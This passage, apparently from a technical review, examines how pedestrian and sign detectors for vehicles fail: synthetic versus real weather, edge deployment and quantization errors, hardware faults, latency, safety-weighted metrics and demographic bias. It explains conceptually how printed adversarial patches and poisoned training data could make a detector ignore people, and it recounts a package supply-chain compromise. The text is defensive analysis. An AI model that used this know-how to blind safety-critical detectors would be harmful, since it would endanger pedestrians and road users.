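In fog with a visibility of 200 m, a pedestrian keeps 69% of the original contrast at 25 m, 47% at 50 m and 22% at 100 m. Simple operations for adding fog to an image ignore distance. One that halves contrast everywhere makes the nearby pedestrian harder to see than real fog would, and the distant one much easier. The average score could therefore be about right without showing that, in real fog, the detector misses the people who are already hardest to detect.

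Studies of monitors, which flag unusual images, confirm that real weather differs from synthetic weather. Becker and colleagues trained a monitor on artificial degradations other than weather. It separated synthetic fog from clear images with an AUROC of at least 98.7% at every fog level, where guessing would give 50%. For real dense fog, the AUROC was 77.4% on one driving dataset and 91.0% on another. For real heavy rain, it was between 64% and 79% on three datasets. Adding synthetic weather to the training images improved all of these results, in one case from 65.0% to 88.5%.

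*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a similar gap. A monitor based on Grounding DINO had a false-positive rate of at most 2% on synthetic fog and about 35% on real rain. The use of synthetic images may explain only part of this gap, because the type of weather also differed. Neither study measured how many objects a detector missed in real weather.

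More direct evidence comes from segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between segmentation models' scores on synthetic corruptions and their scores on real driving images taken in bad weather and at night. Synthetic tests are therefore useful for shortlisting models. But a carmaker can't use them to predict how many pedestrians the chosen model will miss on a wet night, because a correlation between scores doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose.

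Track tests of complete cars show that night-time failures can depend on details such as a pedestrian's clothing. In January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported how well three cars braked for a pedestrian dummy in the dark. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in most runs and did worse when its clothing had reflective strips, while a Subaru nearly always stopped in time. These commercial systems use undisclosed detectors, so the result can't be attributed to any one architecture. But a benchmark that only darkens photographs would not contain the reflective strips.

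### Why a printed pattern can fool a detector

A class score depends on sums over many inputs, and a small change to each input can add up if all the changes push the same way. For one layer with weights $w_i$ and changes $\delta_i$, the raw score changes by:

$$\Delta z=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by 0.04. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the raw score falls by 4, for example from 2.2 (a confidence of 0.90) to −1.8 (a confidence of 0.14). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the raw score by only 0.04. This is why a detector can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail under a manipulation that people can hardly see.

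Real detectors aren't linear, but they have the same weakness. A printed pattern changes only part of the image, so it has to change that part strongly. It can contain features that count heavily against "person" or in favour of "stop sign", and because the receptive fields are large, it also affects grid points outside the pattern. Hiding a person requires pushing every usable box below the cut-off, while creating a false object requires raising only one box above it.

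DetecBench tested changes to individual pixels rather than printed patterns. It found no clear link between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to these attacks, and only a marginal advantage for transformer backbones. Choosing a more accurate detector therefore helps against corruption but not necessarily against manipulation. Changing pixels requires access to the camera's data, and someone with that access could simply replace the picture, whereas anyone can put a printed sticker on a sign.

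### From the laboratory to the road

Distance, viewing angle, sunlight and the camera's processing all change how a printed pattern appears in an image. For the camera used earlier, a sticker 30 cm wide is 29 pixels wide at 21 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. After the image is resized to a width of 640 pixels, the sticker is less than 10 pixels wide, little more than one cell of the finest feature map, and its fine detail is lost. Larger patterns on clothing, posters or vehicles stay visible from further away, and running the detector at full resolution preserves more detail in both the pedestrian and the pattern.

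Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to other systems, so the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

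The researchers identify memory as a likely reason. Once a sign is recognised, many of these systems keep it in memory until the car has passed, so a pattern that hides the sign has to work for the whole approach. The table assumes that the approach lasts 30 frames and that the result in each frame is independent of the others.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Pattern that hides a sign in 90% of frames: success | Pattern that creates a sign in 10% of frames: success |
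|---|---|---|
| One frame is enough | 4% | 96% |
| Three frames in a row | 97.5% | 2.5% |

If one frame is enough to register a sign, memory protects well against attacks that hide signs but makes false signs very easy to create. Requiring several frames makes false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide. The actual figures would be less extreme because real frames aren't independent, and a pattern that works at one angle will probably work at the next. Still, the success rate per image is a poor guide to what the car will do. Results for signs also don't carry over directly to pedestrians, who move and whom a car may have only a second to detect.

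### Defences and informed attackers

The most common defence is to train on manipulated images. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes training YOLOv10 on images in which a pattern, chosen at random from a collection, is placed inside the boxes of people. The detector can learn to ignore patterns like those in the collection. But an attacker who can obtain the retrained detector, or a similar one, can make new patterns for it, so a test using only the old collection will overstate the protection.

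Many defences have failed against attackers who know how they work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they examined by tailoring the attack to each one, even though the defences' developers had already tried to test them against such attackers. Most of the thirteen were designed for image classifiers, but there is little reason to expect an untested filter on a detector to do better.

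A few methods offer a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about them. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2023) covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each partly covered copy. If one copy hides the whole pattern and leaves enough of the pedestrian visible, the detector can still find the pedestrian, whatever the pattern looks like. The guarantee applies only to patterns within an assumed size and to people whom the detector can recognise when partly covered. It is limited to attacks that hide objects, and doesn't stop a pattern from making the detector report an object that isn't there.

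The extra passes add delay. Running the medium YOLO26 on 20 copies of each frame would take about 94 milliseconds on a T4, nearly three times what a 30-frame-per-second camera allows. That might be acceptable for a slow-moving robot, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 2.6 m before it had a result.

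## From trained model to working device

Published accuracy scores usually come from a floating-point model running on a large graphics card. A car or robot runs a converted version of that model. Different code resizes the image, an export tool rewrites the network, a compiler merges layers and often rounds the numbers to 8 bits, and the chip divides its time between the detector and other programs. Any of these steps can change which objects the detector finds, even without retraining.

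### Preparing the image

The device must prepare images exactly as the training code did. In the workshop-tool test by Niżeniec and colleagues, a different resizing method more than doubled accuracy on noisy images. Ultralytics' software keeps an image's proportions when it shrinks it from 1,920 × 1,080 to 640 × 360, and can then add 140-pixel grey bars above and below to make it square. If the device's code stretches the image instead, every person appears 1.78 times as tall for the same width. If it adds the bars but ignores them when converting boxes back, every box lands 420 pixels too low in the camera image.

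Colour errors are harder to spot. OpenCV, a common image library, supplies channels in the order blue, green, red, while YOLO models expect red first. Swapping red and blue turns a red brake light blue but hardly changes a person in grey clothes, so the detector may still appear to work in a quick demonstration.

Mistakes with number formats can ruin a model's accuracy. Gherasim and García Sánchez (2025), in *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models*, ran an image classifier on a tablet with 8-bit arithmetic, and it classified 66% of images correctly. When its input and output also used 8-bit numbers, accuracy fell to 0.08%, no better than guessing. They don't explain the failure, but the app may have scaled the pixels or scores wrongly.

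### Export can switch the head

Export translates the network into a format that the device's runtime can execute. Translation alone reduces accuracy only slightly. Gherasim and García Sánchez found that YOLO11 lost 0.2 to 0.4 mAP points when converted from PyTorch to LiteRT, Google's runtime for mobile devices. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers is usually harmless too. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with YOLO26n on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. Detection time fell from 120 to 46 milliseconds, and every 16-bit box had an IoU of at least 0.946 with the corresponding 32-bit box.

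YOLO26's one-to-one head has to select the 300 best of its 8,400 candidates, an operation called top-K that some runtimes lack. Jocher and colleagues write that export then falls back automatically to the head that needs NMS. Ultralytics lists NCNN, RKNN, Edge TPU and Qualcomm QNN among the formats where this can happen. The number format can also trigger the fallback, as it does in 8-bit exports to LiteRT and 8-bit exports with TensorRT 10.3.0 on Nvidia's JetPack 6. An engineer who requested the one-to-one head can therefore get the other one, and the only notice may be a warning in a build log.

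After the fallback, code written for the one-to-one head receives a table of the wrong shape. If the code crashes, someone will fix it, but a partial fix can be worse than the crash. The one-to-one head outputs a box's corners, while the fallback outputs its centre, width and height. A pedestrian's box spanning 312 to 340 horizontally and 372 to 444 vertically arrives as 326, 408, 28, 72. Code that still expects corners reads a left edge at 326 and a right edge at 28, and may discard the box as invalid. Code that reads the box correctly but doesn't run NMS reports the same pedestrian several times.

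### Rounding to 8 bits

Quantization replaces floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers and run faster on many chips. It maps a number $x$ to one of 256 levels:

$$q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)+z,\qquad \hat{x}=s\,(q-z)$$

Here $s$ is the scale, or step size, $z$ is the level that represents zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the value the network actually uses. Values outside the range are clipped to its nearest end. If a layer's outputs run from −1 to 4.1, the step is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 and $z$ is 50. An output of 0.437 becomes level 72, which represents 0.44. But if one extreme value stretches the range to −1 to 50, the step grows to 0.2. The output of 0.437 then becomes 0.4, and an output of 0.09 becomes zero.

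Static quantization fixes the ranges of layer outputs in advance from sample images, while dynamic quantization measures them during each run (*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, 2025). If the samples contain only daytime scenes, the static ranges may fit headlights at night badly.

Merging layers can make the ranges more uneven. During training, a normalization step after each convolution subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned factor $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Export folds this into the convolution's weights $w$:

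$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w\cdot x+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The result is the same apart from tiny rounding differences. However, if $\gamma$ is 1 for every channel, the weights of a channel with $\sigma=0.01$ become 100 times larger, while those of a channel with $\sigma=1$ don't change. Using one step size for the whole layer would then round many of the second channel's weights to zero. Giving each channel its own step size avoids this.

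Kaur and colleagues found a failure that better calibration cannot fix. Their YOLO26n model put box coordinates of up to 640 and confidence scores of up to 1 in one output table, and the conversion gave the whole table a step of 7.71. A score of 0.85 is 0.11 steps and rounds to zero, so the detector found nothing in any image. Covering 640 in 255 steps requires a step of at least 2.51, and even a perfect score of 1 is less than half of that, so it would still round to zero. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the converted model was the fastest version, at 793 milliseconds per image against 1,929 for the original. Keeping the head in floating point restored the detections at 1,406 milliseconds. Kaur and colleagues link the failure to heads without NMS, but YOLO26's other head also combines coordinates and scores in one table, so it needs the same check.

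Coarse steps also distort small boxes. With a step of 2.51 pixels, the pedestrian at 100 m, who is 3.3 pixels wide in the resized image, becomes either 2.5 or 5 pixels wide. A system that estimates distance from box width would place that person a third too far away or a third too near. The same rounding changes the width of a 100-pixel box by less than 3%. Calculating the final coordinates in floating point avoids this error, but not those from earlier layers.

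The measured accuracy loss from quantization varies widely. On the tablet, static 8-bit conversion lowered mAP by 6.1 to 7.5 points for YOLOv8 and by 6.6 to 8.7 for YOLO11, and larger models did not clearly lose less. Dynamic quantization lowered mAP by at most 0.2 points, but YOLO11 then failed to run on the tablet's neural processor, its fastest chip. On that processor, 8-bit YOLO11 models were only about 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. If the 16-bit version meets the deadline, there is little reason to accept a seven-point loss in a safety function.

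These figures combine small and large objects. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) separates them, though it tests a transformer. Converting the model to integer arithmetic without retraining reduced accuracy much more on VisDrone, a set of drone images, than on COCO, and the loss was greatest for small objects.

### When the chip lacks an operation

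Karki and colleagues had to change the network to fit their FPGA. They replaced attention with a substitute that multiplies each cell's query only by the same cell's key, so it doesn't carry information between distant parts of the image. The table shows mAP for the original network, the retrained network with the substitute, and the 8-bit version on the chip.

| Model | KITTI: original | Adapted | On the chip | COCO: original | Adapted | On the chip |
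|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 63 | 63 | 34 | 33 | 27 | 26 |
| YOLO11n | 63 | 60 | 59 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| YOLO26n | 62 | 58 | 51 | 36 | 31 | 29 |

YOLOv8n lost 29 points on KITTI's driving images at the last step but only one on COCO. This difference seems more likely to come from a badly chosen range than from a general limit of 8-bit numbers. A carmaker that tested the chip only on COCO would have missed the loss on KITTI.

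Sapkota and Karkee write that YOLO26 keeps nearly the same mAP when quantized to 8 bits, partly because it has no Distribution Focal Loss. But on this chip, YOLO26n lost at least as much mAP as YOLO11n on all four datasets with ordinary boxes. The claim may hold for some runtimes, but a buyer shouldn't assume it holds for a new one.

### Late frames

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices*, timed YOLO and RT-DETR models on three Nvidia boards. Including image preparation and post-processing, most models took 10 to 20 milliseconds on the fastest board and roughly 25 to 80 on the slowest. The number of arithmetic operations predicted these times poorly. Timing only the accelerator is also misleading. Karki and colleagues cite an earlier YOLOv8 design that reached 195 frames per second on the FPGA fabric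 but only about 24 end to end.

Averages hide the frames that matter most. The table uses invented figures for a camera at 30 frames per second.

| Share of frames finished in time | Time (ms) | One slower frame every | Travel at 50 km/h | Travel at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | – | 0.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 99% | 45 | 3.3 seconds | 0.6 m | 1.3 m |
| 99.9% | 110 | 33 seconds | 1.5 m | 3.1 m |
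| 99.99% | 250 | 5.6 minutes | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |

A single frame that takes 250 milliseconds to process adds less than 0.03 milliseconds to the average over 10,000 frames. A late frame can delay those behind it. If one frame takes 110 milliseconds and the rest take 25, a system that processes every frame in order needs about ten more frames to catch up. Skipping to the newest frame avoids the backlog.

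Delays occur when other programs compete for memory, when the device gets hot or reaches its power limit, and when NMS has many candidates to process. Kaur and colleagues found that detection was 1.49 times slower in the Jetson's 7-watt mode than in its 15-watt mode. Their Raspberry Pi ran for 30 minutes without slowing down, but the room was at 21 °C, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform in a sealed box in the sun. They timed 220 images, far too few to find a delay that affects one frame in 1,000.

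A watchdog timer can report a late result, but its time limit must be set carefully. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) describes an earlier study on small boards in which tight limits raised false alarms in up to 30% of fault-free runs, mostly because programs competed for memory. In the paper's own tests, three YOLO models maintained their frame rate on badly degraded images. The "faults" in the title are these degraded images, so the results don't cover hardware errors.

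### Flipped bits

Radiation or a failing circuit can flip a bit in memory. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its order of magnitude in eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest of these turns a weight of 0.01 into about $3.4\times10^{36}$. One flip changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, so quantization probably limits the damage, as long as the scale factors stay intact.

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in 32-bit detectors. A random flip in an intermediate result silently changed the number of misses or false alarms in 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and a random flip in a weight did so in 1.5% to 4.2%. The table gives the average damage in the affected images.

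| Detector and images | False boxes added: intermediate result | Weight | Correct detections lost: intermediate result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 198 | 42% | 23% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 59 | 41% | 22% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 7 | 16% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |

Average precision was a misleading measure of the effects of faults. One kind of fault cut YOLOv3's score on KITTI from 89.4 to 34.4, although it corrupted only about 3% of images. Faster R-CNN's score hardly changed, even though some images lost a third of their detections.

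A bit that stays stuck is more dangerous, because tracking over several frames can't filter out the errors it causes. In a driving video, a random stuck bit in YOLOv3 had a 1.8% to 3% chance of creating a ghost object that persisted for at least 10 of 15 frames.

These percentages apply only after a fault has occurred and don't measure how often faults occur. Modeling a fault as a single bit flip may also be too simple. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a graphics chip's logic and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit.

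A chip can also give wrong answers without any visible sign of a fault. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put an FPGA running an image classifier in a proton beam. In one event, it gave wrong answers for 39 images in a row while running at its normal speed and with nothing unusual in the system log. At 30 frames per second, that would last 1.3 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres.

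Protection ranges from cheap to expensive:

- Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. In neutron-beam tests of YOLO and other networks, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that it reduced errors, but serious ones less than harmless ones. It also led to more detected failures that stopped the program.
- Range clipping limits each layer's outputs to values seen in normal use, which blocks the huge numbers that exponent flips create. *Global Clipper* (2024) tested such methods on YOLOv3, SSD and two transformers. Clipping can't catch a wrong value that looks normal.
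- Running the network twice and comparing the results doubles the time, from 4.7 to 9.4 milliseconds for the medium YOLO26 on a T4. It catches most passing errors, but not a corrupted weight that both runs read. A checksum of the stored weights covers that case.
- Processing one test image with a known answer every second takes about 3% of the capacity at 30 frames per second. It would probably have exposed the fault in the proton beam within a second.

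### Tampered software and weights

In December 2024, attackers compromised the Ultralytics package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. They exploited a weakness in the company's automated release process to publish versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. The public source code on GitHub didn't contain the malicious code. Two more infected versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed within days. On a vehicle computer, a miner would compete with the detector for processing time, and the same access could have let attackers alter the detector or steal training data.

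An attacker can also poison the training data. If someone adds street images in which people carrying a certain symbol have no labels, the detector may learn to ignore anyone with that symbol while still scoring normally on ordinary tests. Altered weights can have the same effect, and a company that downloads pretrained weights inherits any alterations. Some weights files, including those in PyTorch's traditional format, can also run code when a program opens them.

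A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would not necessarily have stopped the first two infected Ultralytics versions, because they came out of the company's own release process. Pinning every package to an exact version and cryptographic hash keeps new releases out of the build until someone approves them. Weights, training data and calibration images need recorded hashes too. These checks can't reveal a backdoor that was already in a file when it was signed or hashed, so the origin of the data and weights matters as much as the checks.

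The final check is to run the finished software on the target device. The law may also require this after a change. Engineers can store recorded frames with the original model's outputs, replay the frames through the device's whole pipeline, and compare boxes and scores. They should count lost detections separately for small and distant people. The replay should run for hours at the highest intended temperature, with all other programs active, so that it also records late frames. Engineers should repeat it after any change to the runtime, driver, power mode or calibration set.

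## Measuring errors by their consequences

Replaying recordings on the finished device shows which detections have changed, but not which changes matter. Missing a pedestrian in front of the car is far worse than missing one on a distant pavement, but mAP counts both misses equally.

### What mAP hides

If average precision for "person" on COCO falls by eight points and the other 79 classes stay the same, mAP falls by only 0.1 points. Tighter boxes can raise mAP even if the detector finds no additional objects. mAP also summarises performance across all confidence cut-offs, while a braking system uses only one or two.

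Suppose a test set contains 20 pedestrians 10 m from the car and 80 pedestrians 45 m away. Detector A misses ten of the distant pedestrians, and detector B misses ten of the near ones. Both have a recall of 90%, even though B misses half of the near pedestrians and A misses none. If their confidence scores and false alarms are also alike, they have the same average precision too.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) show in *One Metric to Measure them All* that detectors with opposite faults can also have equal average precision. In their example, one detector finds every object but half its boxes are false alarms, while another has no false alarms but misses half the objects. The score can also change with how a program fills the gaps between points on the precision-recall curve, especially for rare classes, which have few points.

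### Weighting errors by risk

The localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error combines misses, false alarms and loose boxes, and can help to choose a cut-off. Oksuz and colleagues measure looseness as (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ), where τ is the matching threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.75 counts as half an error. LRP needs only ordinary labels, and reporting its three parts separately would distinguish the two faulty detectors above. But every miss counts as one error, wherever the object is. If A and B each produce five false alarms and their correct boxes have an average looseness of 0.3, both have an LRP error of (10 + 5 + 27) / 105 = 0.40.

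Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort objects into three groups and report recall for each:

- imminent risks, which the car would hit before it could stop if both kept their present velocity
- potential risks, which it could hit in that time if either changed speed or direction
- everything else

This requires the position, size, heading and velocity of the car and every object, plus the system's reaction time. The method has no weights to choose, but its physical limits are crude because it assumes that anything can accelerate at 7.5 m/s² in any direction. A car at 50 km/h takes about two seconds to stop, and by then a pedestrian accelerating at that rate would be running at 55 km/h.

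An object counts as found if the predicted boxes cover enough of it, whatever their class. That suits collision avoidance, but a single box around the whole image would make every object count as found, so the measure has to be read alongside precision. In a trial on 24 driving sequences, 952 of 27,973 labelled objects were potential risks and none were imminent risks. Ordinary driving data may therefore contain no examples of imminent risks, the most important group.

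Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa_d=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d^2}{D^2}\right),\qquad \kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Here $d$ is the object's distance and $D$ is the distance at which it stops mattering. The other two terms have the same form, but one uses the closest distance at which the object would pass the car and the other uses the time until then. The inputs are positions and velocities, and the user chooses all three limits. Weighted recall is roughly the total weight of the objects found divided by the total weight of all objects. Weighted precision weights false alarms in the same way, so a phantom car straight ahead lowers the score more than one in a field.

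The table applies these measures to detectors A and B for a car travelling at 30 km/h and pedestrians standing 3 m to the side of its path. The limits are 50 m, 20 m and 8 seconds.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LRP error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recall for potential risks | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted recall, distance term only | 0.94 | 0.72 |
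| Weighted recall, all three terms | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With all three terms, the difference between A and B disappears. Someone who will be 3 m from the car as it passes gets a $\kappa_r$ of 0.98 even when still 45 m away, and one high term brings the whole weight close to 1. The measure then barely distinguishes a person the car will reach in one second from one it will reach in five.

Another weakness of weighted recall is that it uses the estimated positions of the objects found. Suppose two objects each have a true weight of 0.5. If the detector misses one and places the other so close that its weight becomes 0.9, weighted recall is 0.9 / 1.0, or 90%. Weighted precision would fall to 56%, so the two metrics need to be reported together.

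Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first published in 2020, also consider how badly a collision would hurt someone. Their detection score is:

$$S_D=f_c\,f_t\,\frac{\mathrm{MODA}+\mathrm{MODP}}{2}$$

MODA is 1 minus the number of misses and false alarms per real object, and MODP is the average IoU of correct boxes, adjusted so that nearby objects need a closer fit. The factor $f_t$ depends on detection delay, and $f_c$ depends on the worst missed object that could come within a safety distance. $f_c$ is 0.9 if a collision with that object would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if death is likely. In one street scene, a single missed cyclist reduced the score to 0, although precision was 100%. The score's inputs include object types, speeds and the braking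 that the weather allows.

The four values of $f_c$ come from dividing up the range by hand, not from accident data. The verbal ratings are just as arbitrary. Volk and colleagues call a score of 0.5 "good", while Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), who adapted the scale in *EPSM*, call the same score "bad".

EPSM rates object and lane detection together. For a vehicle $t$ seconds from a collision, the criticality is:

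$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{3(t-2.5)}}$$

This gives 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. Other terms cover near misses and traffic from behind, and any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres gets the full value of 1. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply criticality by a severity based on accident statistics, which is less arbitrary than choosing the values by hand. But they then count the worst object 16 times and the second worst four times. (The paper sorts the objects in increasing order, which would give the least important one the factor of 16, so it presumably means the reverse.)

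The severity model also needs each pedestrian's age, which driving datasets rarely include. If the model's speeds are in km/h, an impact at 50 km/h has a severity of about 0.50 for an eight-year-old and 0.72 for a 70-year-old, so missing the child would lower the score less.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on simulated crashes, using an artificial sensor model instead of a real detector. In one crash, the sensor missed a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The object score therefore responds to danger as intended, but the test can't show whether detectors with higher scores cause fewer crashes.

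### Rankings and simulated crashes

Weighted scores change the ranking of detectors, though sometimes only among near ties. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine 3D detectors on detecting cars, using 1,500 combinations of their three limits. The ranking differed from the ranking by average precision in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the car to count as a match, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 m away. But in one of their clearest examples, the leader on average precision was ahead by 0.837 to 0.835 and behind by 0.877 to 0.881 on the weighted version, and differences that small are weak grounds for choosing a detector.

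Volk and colleagues found larger changes. RRC in the table is an older single-stage detector, and the motorway and country road are simulated.

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | Safety score | Motorway: mAP | Safety score | Country road: mAP | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

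On the motorway, RRC ranked last by mAP and first by safety score. It found only 4% of the objects, but according to the researchers, these included the most relevant ones. The country road had only two other objects, so a single detection could decide the result.

A new ranking is an improvement only if it predicts crashes better. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, using the driving simulator CARLA. They trained eight lidar detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and had all 16 versions drive the same 36 routes with the same planner. Testing one version took three days, while calculating the offline scores took about four minutes. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the number of collisions. Its last column comes from a separate simulation in earlier work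 by Liao, Cheng and colleagues, which they report in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026).

| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by closeness | 0.955 | – |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |

NDS combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. NDS-USC also checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object. If a lorry's rear is 20 m away, estimates of 18 m and 22 m are equally wrong under most scores, but only the 22 m estimate lowers NDS-USC. The original paper, *USC* (2022), had left open whether the rule would make a whole driving system safer.

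Ordinary average precision therefore predicted collisions fairly well in one study and less well in the other. Weighting by closeness looks worthwhile, though the weighted score was worse at predicting overall driving performance, which also counts how much of the route the car completes. With 16 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.903 is about 0.74 to 0.97, so small differences in the table mean little. Half of the versions were only partly trained, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than it would be among fully trained ones. Schreier and colleagues tested lidar detectors, so the figures may not apply to camera-based YOLO detectors.

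None of these simulations tested Bansal and colleagues' recall groups, Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weights, Volk and colleagues' score or EPSM. Until someone tests them, recall by distance and false alarms per hour are safer to report, because they need few assumptions and readers can apply their own weights.

Simulated crashes can be too rare to be the only measure of a detector's errors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared several ways of deciding where in the image to run a detector. In 465 simulated drives, the best method had two collisions that braking could have prevented, and the others had between five and eight. Because such collisions were so rare, the study also counted missed braking and unnecessary hard braking, which are more frequent than crashes and easier to trace to a particular detection. The best method had the fewest of both.

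### Training for safer boxes

Liao and colleagues also used a safety measure in training. Their ego-centric IoU gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. At a point $\rho$ metres from the car, on an object whose centre is $\rho_G$ metres away, the weight is:

$$\omega=\left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For a car extending from 8 to 12 m away and $\alpha=2$, the near end has a weight of 1.56 and the far end 0.69. A predicted box shifted closer still covers the near end, so it scores better than one shifted farther away by the same distance.

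The researchers trained two camera-based 3D detectors for six more passes with either the original loss or the new one. With $\alpha=4$, the new loss raised NDS-USC slightly for both detectors, from 64.2 to 65.4 for one and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other, without lowering mAP.

In SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and route planning together, the new loss cut the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, or by 30%, while NDS fell by one point. The researchers tested it open-loop, comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, which can't react to the car. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, so the reduction amounts to roughly two frames per test. Averaging over ten training runs makes the reduction less likely to be a fluke, but every run used the same recordings.

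A system with a low collision rate on recorded data may still drive poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems on recorded data and in simulation. The collision part of the recorded-data score had a correlation of only 0.45 with driving quality in simulation, partly because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum. A score that also counted progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90.

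### Which people detectors miss

A detector can have high recall overall and still miss one group of people much more often than another. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators judged each pedestrian's sex and whether the person was a child or an adult. Only one dataset, from the United States, had skin-tone labels. The study included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and counted a person as missed if no box reached an IoU of 0.50. The table gives the percentage missed.

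| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8 | 43.9 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. The difference was significant for all eight detectors, and in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. On average, the detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse detection of children.

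Size probably explains much of the gap. With the camera used earlier, an adult 1.7 m tall is 68 pixels tall at 50 m, while a child 1.1 m tall is that size in the image at 32 m. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, but they don't compare children with adults of the same size in the image. That comparison would show whether more training images of children might help or whether the camera needs more resolution. Whatever the cause, the relevant comparison for the safety of a child in the road is between children and adults at the same distance.

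They also checked whether the small number of children, 591 against 19,524 adults, had distorted the result. Removing up to 80% of the adults from the test hardly changed the gap. This rules out one statistical problem, but the training data may still have contained too few children.

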